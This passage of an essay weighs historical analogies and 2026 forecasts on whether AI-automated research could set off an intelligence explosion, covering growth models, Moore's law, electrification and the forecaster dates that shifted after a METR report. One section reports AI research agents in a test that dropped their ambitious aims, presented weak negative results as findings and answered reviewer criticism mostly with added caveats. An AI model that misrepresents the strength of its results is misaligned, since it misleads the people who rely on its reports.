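Here y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about a third less time. B plays the same role as λ−β in the Jones equation when AI does all the research, and 0.55 is well above the 0.2 in the earlier accelerating example. With random shocks included, the median year in which Roodman's model reaches infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but thinks the result might point to either a collapse or much faster growth, with AI as the most plausible cause of faster growth.

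### Can we trust the long-run curves?

The early data are very poor. DeLong (2026) calls a set of long-run figures in *The Practice & Scope of Economic History* "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses". Hanson's output figures come mostly from an earlier DeLong series, much of which DeLong built from population estimates by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income. For most of history, that series is therefore largely a record of population rather than an independent measure of output. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes Hanson's complaints about the population figures before 10,000 BC, but finds that its own overall conclusions don't seem to depend on those figures. In a reply to the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman concedes that "the data are so bad" that complicated mathematics may add little to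 an ordinary verbal argument.

The recent data are much better, and they don't fit the pattern of accelerating growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the date at least partly as a joke, and it has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy, which published Roodman's summary of this work.

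The models of output also imply faster recent growth than has occurred. If we ignore the smaller terms in Roodman's model, an explosion in 2047 implies that the world economy was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Hanson's preferred model implies about 5.5% around 2020. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year on average.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives a good explanation for the slowdown: richer families began to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Until then, more output had supported more people, who came up with more ideas. Afterwards, extra output no longer produced extra inventors, and income per person in the leading economies grew at a steady rate for 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that the most plausible growth models predict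 both the earlier acceleration and the later steady growth, because in these models growth accelerates only while more output leads to more people.

AI could restore the missing link, since a laboratory can use cheaper computation to run more AI researchers. The slowdown since the 1960s is therefore weak evidence against an AI-driven acceleration. But the earlier speed-up is also weak evidence that software could accelerate by itself, because people, tools and farmland all expanded together for most of history, while a software explosion would have to happen with a fixed supply of chips. The long-run record is a better analogy for an acceleration in which software, chip production and robots all contribute to each other's growth.

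### Why did Moore's law need so many more researchers?

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend called Moore's law, but the industry had to keep adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, and that research productivity was falling in every industry examined.

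In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this result to argue against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. Even a small decline would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

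This leaves out the growth in the number of researchers. Moore's law delivered about 21 doublings from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, the industry would have had far more than it needed to keep up that pace, and progress would have accelerated. These figures imply returns to research, r, of about 5, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

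So Moore's law doesn't support Thorstad's conclusion nearly as well as an 18-fold fall in productivity suggests. However, we can't apply an r of 5 to AI. Chip companies were using better design software every year, which the count of researchers leaves out. Doubling the transistors on a chip also doesn't necessarily double the research that a computer can do. Estimates of r from AI software are much closer to 1, and some are below 1 after allowing for scarce compute.

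It is also unclear why chip research got harder. *Below the Surface* (2026) points out that the industry was approaching physical limits while its costs rose, and that the two causes are hard to separate. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. AI software must have limits too, but nobody knows whether they are as close.

Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Such a bottleneck would rule out unlimited acceleration, but if AI could speed up nine-tenths of the work, research could still become up to ten times faster.

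Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that doubling computing power doubles intelligence. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. We need to know how much each gain adds to research, which chess ratings don't measure.

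Thorstad argues against the very strong claim that growth will continue until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He accepts that falling productivity may not be a severe obstacle to a few steps beyond current knowledge. Those few steps could be enough for several years of AI progress to happen in one year.

A more recent version of the sceptical case, Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), uses AI data to estimate that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. That gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found.

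### Computers that help to design computers

Engineers laid out the first chips by hand, but nobody could design a modern chip without software that runs on earlier chips. Engineers have used chips to design better chips for decades. Thorstad's figures show the best chips going from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, which is about 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every two years on average. That growth is very fast, but the doubling time didn't shrink towards zero.

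People still decided what chips to build, and each new design still had to go through a factory. A computer that checks a circuit a thousand times as fast doesn't make the factory finish sooner or give the company a thousand times as many engineers. Better tools may have helped offset the rising difficulty of the work. If so, Moore's law would have slowed earlier without them.

The history of chip design is good evidence that a feedback loop isn't enough for runaway progress. But the analogy fails if AI takes over the work that people still had to do. A design program from 1990 could place transistors but couldn't invent a new kind of chip. AI at the laboratories is now somewhere between a tool and a researcher, so the history of chip design may describe the present quite well but be a poor guide to fully automated research.

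### Electrification and the wait for productivity

Electricity took decades to raise productivity. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. They took about two more decades to supply half, and manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

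The delay had much to do with how factories used power. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the shaft's motion to every machine. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines to suit the work. But owners had little reason to abandon buildings and equipment that still worked.

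David's account is mostly about adoption. Engineers had a useful motor long before most factories used it well, so the delay doesn't show that research on electricity was slow. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes how people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to transform the world much faster than electricity did. That expectation is also about adoption, and it could be wrong even if AI research accelerated when they expect it to.

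A laboratory that automates its own research has far less to rebuild than a factory switching to electric motors. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI coding from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. No factory owner could have adopted electric motors that quickly. But a laboratory can spend more on AI without reorganising its research around it, and one that gives agents its old procedures may resemble a factory that installed electric motors but kept its old drive shafts.

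Electrification is a better guide to the slower loops, which run through chip factories and robots. These loops require new buildings, and owners will compare the cost of those with the cost of keeping what they have. A long delay in these loops would matter a great deal if software couldn't sustain its own acceleration, but much less if it could.

### Did human evolution produce a sudden jump?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligent AI, sees human evolution as evidence for sudden gains in intelligence. He notes that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic design, yet only people build cities and rockets. Evolution produced the difference in a few million years, after hundreds of millions of years of animals with brains. He infers that fairly small improvements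 to a mind can have enormous effects, and that each further improvement need not take vastly more effort than the last.

Hanson's figures fit part of this account. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, while the output of human hunters doubled every 224,000 years. Growth became about 150 times as fast once people could accumulate tools and knowledge.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for science, technology or the ability to build up a culture. A simple change could therefore make an animal much better at technology. People's advantage over chimpanzees is far smaller at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for. AI developers, by contrast, are already trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early and in small steps. Christiano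 therefore expects AI progress to be more gradual.

Suppose an engineer spends ten years making a car faster and nobody has ever thought about its fuel use. An afternoon's work might halve the fuel bill, but it would be very surprising if it doubled the top speed. Christiano thinks human evolution is like the fuel bill, which had been neglected, and AI development is like the top speed, which the engineer had already worked hard to improve.

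Christiano's argument is a strong reason to doubt a sudden jump in abilities that laboratories can measure and train, such as coding. It is weaker for abilities they can't yet train well. Continual learning, or learning deep new skills during ordinary use, could be one, since developers want it but have no method that works reliably. If someone found such a method, AI might improve as abruptly as our ancestors did.

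Humans also went through a very long delay before they began farming. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for only about the last 12,000, so about 96% of human history came before farming. The brain changed far less over that time than people's accumulated knowledge did. In the terms Genewein and colleagues use, nearly all the growth since farming began has been "memetic" (through shared knowledge) rather than "genetic" (through a better learner). AI could have a similar period in which capable models slowly build up methods. It would probably be much shorter, because copies of a model can share what they learn almost immediately, which the first farmers couldn't do.

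Evolution produced cleverer animals through mutation and selection, but the process did not become better at producing them in the way that AI might become better at designing AI. Human evolution can show that a better mind has large effects, but it includes no example of a mind redesigning itself.

### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

AI's progress in mathematics is the fastest of the analogies. Patel recalls that AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they moved on to open problems, and OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to make similar progress in AI research within a few years at most.

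Toby Ord has pointed out that AI can automate proofs but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. The ability may also matter less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants a method that works. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that proofs are only a by-product. If so, AI has mastered the less important part of mathematics, but the corresponding part of AI research, finding methods that work, is most of what laboratories pay for.

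Patel also thinks someone persistent enough could find many improvements in AI research. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because the main ideas were already available. AI is very good at combining ideas from neighbouring fields and at trying thousands of possibilities without getting bored.

The main weakness of the analogy is that new training methods are slower and more expensive to test than proofs are to check. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and conclusively. According to Collas, AI has solved long-open mathematical problems for a few thousand dollars each. Researchers can judge a new training method only by experiment, and large experiments cost far more than a few thousand dollars. An AI system could produce many good ideas in a morning, but finding out which of them work could take months.

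It may also be hard to decide what to measure. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a good measure, one that AI can't do well on without really improving. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that such measures exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that improve one measure often help with other tasks. For example, the transformer began as a way to translate text and turned out to be good at generating images.

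That is a reasonable answer to Wu, but the measurements would still take a lot of compute, because each of Patel's tests needs a trained model and the general relativity test would need one trained from scratch on old texts. Patel's stronger evidence is that much of the progress in pretraining data has come from better filtering and from text that models generate. AI researchers can do that work without experts from other fields, and small experiments can test some of it.

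Parts of mathematics are also hard to check. In an interview, Patel and the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discuss how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough. AI has advanced most in the parts of mathematics where results can be checked quickly. We should therefore expect progress in AI research to be similarly uneven, very fast on efficient code and slower on choosing a research direction.

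Lambert (2026) makes a similar prediction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. Lambert expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run models on large numbers of chips. This would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to produce dramatically different kinds of models. Good ideas would become more valuable as they became easier to carry out.

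AI research seems to have started to follow mathematics. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This very rapid change in who leads the work doesn't show an equally rapid change in results, since the people who used to lead those projects would also have achieved something.

AI's progress in mathematics shows how quickly learning can take AI from poor to excellent in one field. This is good evidence that AI could soon do most AI research, but much weaker evidence that the research would then keep accelerating. AI got better at mathematics because people trained better models, and solving the Navier–Stokes problem did little to produce the next model. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly suggests that an AI system that surpasses people at AI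 research might still need data from other fields before it could surpass experts in them.

### What the analogies have in common

The cases differ most in whether progress increased the supply of researchers.

| Case | Did progress bring more researchers? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World economy before the demographic transition | Yes, through a growing population | Growth accelerated over thousands of years |
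| Leading economies since then | Only weakly | Income per person grew steadily |
| Chip-making | Companies had to hire them | Steady doubling for about 40 years |
| Electrification | No | Productivity rose after a delay of decades |
| Human evolution | Not until culture began | Slow growth, then much faster growth |
| Mathematics | Yes, as laboratories trained better AI | Very fast gains over about three years |

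In the only long acceleration in the table that fed itself, more output brought more people, and more people brought more ideas. This supports the Jones equation's prediction about automated research, although the early data are too poor to measure the effect precisely. By contrast, chip-making had a strong feedback loop and an r well above 1, but no automatic supply of new researchers.

No workforce in these cases could grow within minutes of an improvement. Extra food took a generation to produce extra inventors, while an AI laboratory can start more copies of a model the same day it becomes cheaper to run. The cases also don't show what happens when the number of researchers multiplies but the equipment for their experiments doesn't, because farmers cleared new land, chip companies built new factories, and mathematicians needed almost no equipment.

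Farming, science and electricity all spread for decades or millennia before they changed the growth of the wider economy. Most of that time went on raising children, rebuilding factories and passing knowledge from person to person. AI research largely avoids these delays, but it still needs training runs and experiments, which no earlier acceleration depended on.

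## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Forecasters rely mostly on recent data from the AI companies because recursive self-improvement has no close precedent. In November 2026, several of them brought their dates forward because METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. The new dates are hard to compare because people are forecasting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes between two events in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). One is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The other is the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task. Other forecasters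 date different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people date, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In another episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debates Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

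In an older forecast, Tom Davidson's median time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them was 2.9 years, according to a commenter on *The AI explosion might never happen*. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2023.

| Forecaster and date | Event | When, or how likely | What follows |
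|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, by June 2023 | AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 2.9 years (80% interval 0.8–12.5) | Significantly superhuman AI within a year |
| Nesov, August 2026 | AI automates model-building | 2028–2032 | Runaway progress by 2040–2050 at the latest |
| Cotra, 6 November 2026 | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year | No separate estimate |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |
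| Patel, 13 November | AI equals the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months | AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 within a year | No separate estimate |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Much broader superhuman AI soon afterwards |
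| Kokotajlo, 27 November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | Over 50% chance of AI better than any expert before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

None of the November forecasts estimates the length of the transition period. The closest milestone that most of them date is automated research, and acceleration could become self-sustaining before or after that. Cotra's figure also assumes that the labour uplift keeps growing, and she calls it a naive extrapolation.

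Erdil's two figures are consistent because full automation presumably means automating the whole economy, which could take many years even if AI research moved faster. The debaters also disagree less than "2027" and "2040" suggest. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20% and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, and both agree that this isn't a huge difference.

### How one report moved the dates

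The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group expected less of a speed-up from AI before full automation. After coding agents improved faster than the group had expected, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

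METR's report came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So the report contradicted the assumption that AI wouldn't help much until it could do nearly everything, which was the reason for pushing back the forecast in December.

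They then estimated the new date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the labour uplift that staff report gave mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027.
- Extending the rise in AI's contribution per point on the capabilities index gave July or December 2027.
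- Keeping only the runs of their own model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on data from one company. The last method, which keeps only the model runs that match a surprising result, works well if the model is right and the result was just unlikely. But if the model left something out, such as a one-off advance in late 2025, the remaining runs will match November's pace for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

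Mowshowitz thinks the group is right to shorten its timelines but may be overreacting. He finds it odd that people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace. He also points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly shift the dates in forecasts of exponential growth.

Recent experience favours forecasters who gave earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. But people were still directing the research during this period, so the results test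 forecasts about automation better than forecasts about what comes after it.

### What researchers said before the acceleration

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025, just before the period in which METR found faster progress. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The questions covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks and rules would follow.

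Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI would get good at coding, then take over parts of research, then run whole research cycles. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Several participants noted that people who believe in automated research tend to move to the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. The interviews can't show which group is better informed.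 Because there were so many refusals and the sample was deliberately varied, the counts don't measure opinion in the field.

The participants' answers are more useful as a record of what they thought would change their minds. One participant named a tenfold uplift to researchers as a milestone. Cotra now estimates the uplift at Anthropic to be about tenfold, although that figure is uncertain. However, 15 participants distinguished having and judging ideas from running experiments, and often expected ideas to be the harder part for AI.

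### Can AI do open-ended research yet?

A test from August 2026 suggests that those participants had a point. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

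The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the human authors', but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

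Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the failures, such as ignoring the budget, look fixable with ordinary training. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Poor judgement about which evidence would settle a question is a more serious problem for forecasts of full automation in 2027.

The result is compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, where people still make the most important choices. It is a reason to expect automated research to arrive later, but it doesn't show how fast progress would be afterwards.

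Other forecasts of this first date vary too. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, says that if trends hold, AI agents may match people on challenging months-long research projects in under a decade. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that put the automation of months-long AI research projects in mid-2028.

### What would turn a fast forecast into a slow one?

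Two forecasters who agree that AI will do all AI research from 2028 can still disagree enormously about the next few years. The table starts from a fast forecast and changes one assumption at a time. The fast forecast starts with automated research eight times as fast, returns to research of 1.5, and no slowdown from a shortage of chips. Software efficiency used to double every six months, so ten years of progress at that rate is 20 doublings. The calculation uses the Jones equation with λ at 0.6 and isn't any forecaster's own.

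| Change to the fast forecast | Time for ten earlier years of software progress |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| Software can't double more than once a month | 20 months |
| Research starts twice as fast instead of eight times | 22 months |
| Experiment compute matters as much as labour | 31 months |
| Returns to research are 0.75 | 76 months |
| Research starts twice as fast, and compute matters as much as labour | 125 months |

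The scenario in the last row takes slightly longer than the original ten years. Neither of its two changes is extreme, but together they turn a five-month explosion into no acceleration. Forecasters who agree about most things can therefore still give very different dates.

*Compute and labour.* Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving across many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, also cites "data and compute bottlenecks", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, but these AI researchers would still need compute for experiments.

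*Limits on parallel work.* In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that an explosion requires a closed loop, bigger improvements from each new model and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to break these conditions and progress to look more linear than exponential. A mild version of this friction is a fixed limit on the speed of research, as in the table's second row, which still allows ten years of progress in less than two. For Lambert to be right, the friction would have to grow as AI improved.

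A forecaster might accept rapid gains in AI research but doubt that they would spread to medicine or management. Patel replies that GPT-6 is narrow too, since it can't do a video editor's job, yet it is better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He expects AI researchers to make that much progress in a single year and produce a generally capable system.

Patel's reply works if broad skills only need more of the same progress. In the unchanged fast forecast, 40 doublings instead of 20 would add only about ten days, because later doublings come so quickly. The reply is much weaker if a skill depends on data that takes time to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data would slow progress, since AI that has surpassed people can't learn its next skills from human examples. But it argues that the slowdown is about the same at every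 stage. If each step took 50% longer, the five months in the table would become eight, and progress would still accelerate.

That depends on AI being able to make its own data faster as it improves. It probably can in programming. But a two-year medical trial still takes two years when a more capable AI designs it, so the delay in such fields could grow relative to everything else. A forecast of automated AI research in 2027 can therefore be right even if a forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2028 is wrong.

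### How much should one fast year count?

Naam estimated in September that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. One of his reasons was that he saw no sign of acceleration, but METR's later report found one. Even so, he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he says that he could be wrong and asks for better data.

He estimates that the feedback's current strength is 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If new staff and chips alone would improve AI by 1%, then at a strength of 0.2 the better AI adds another 0.2%, that improvement adds 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. In general, a constant strength *s* below 1 makes progress 1/(1−*s*) times as fast as it would be without feedback.

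| Strength of feedback | Pace it eventually supports |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2, Naam's estimate | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.6, from the figures for Anthropic by Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, the feedback has a strength of 0.4, which is at least twice what Naam thought but less than half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. The true strength could be higher, because the pace takes time to build up, or lower, if staff got a one-time boost from learning to use coding agents well. If the overall pace has risen only 1.3-fold, which wouldn't surprise METR, then AI has sped progress up about 1.2-fold, which is consistent with Naam's estimate.

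So one fast year is strong evidence that AI matters to AI research, but much weaker evidence for an explosion in 2027. The fast forecasts also depend on the feedback continuing to strengthen. Lifland and colleagues give a reason to expect this: each recent point on the capabilities index seems to have added more to research than the one before. If they are right, Anthropic's pace should climb well past its present level during 2027, but if the feedback strength stays near 0.4, the pace should level off close to where it is now.
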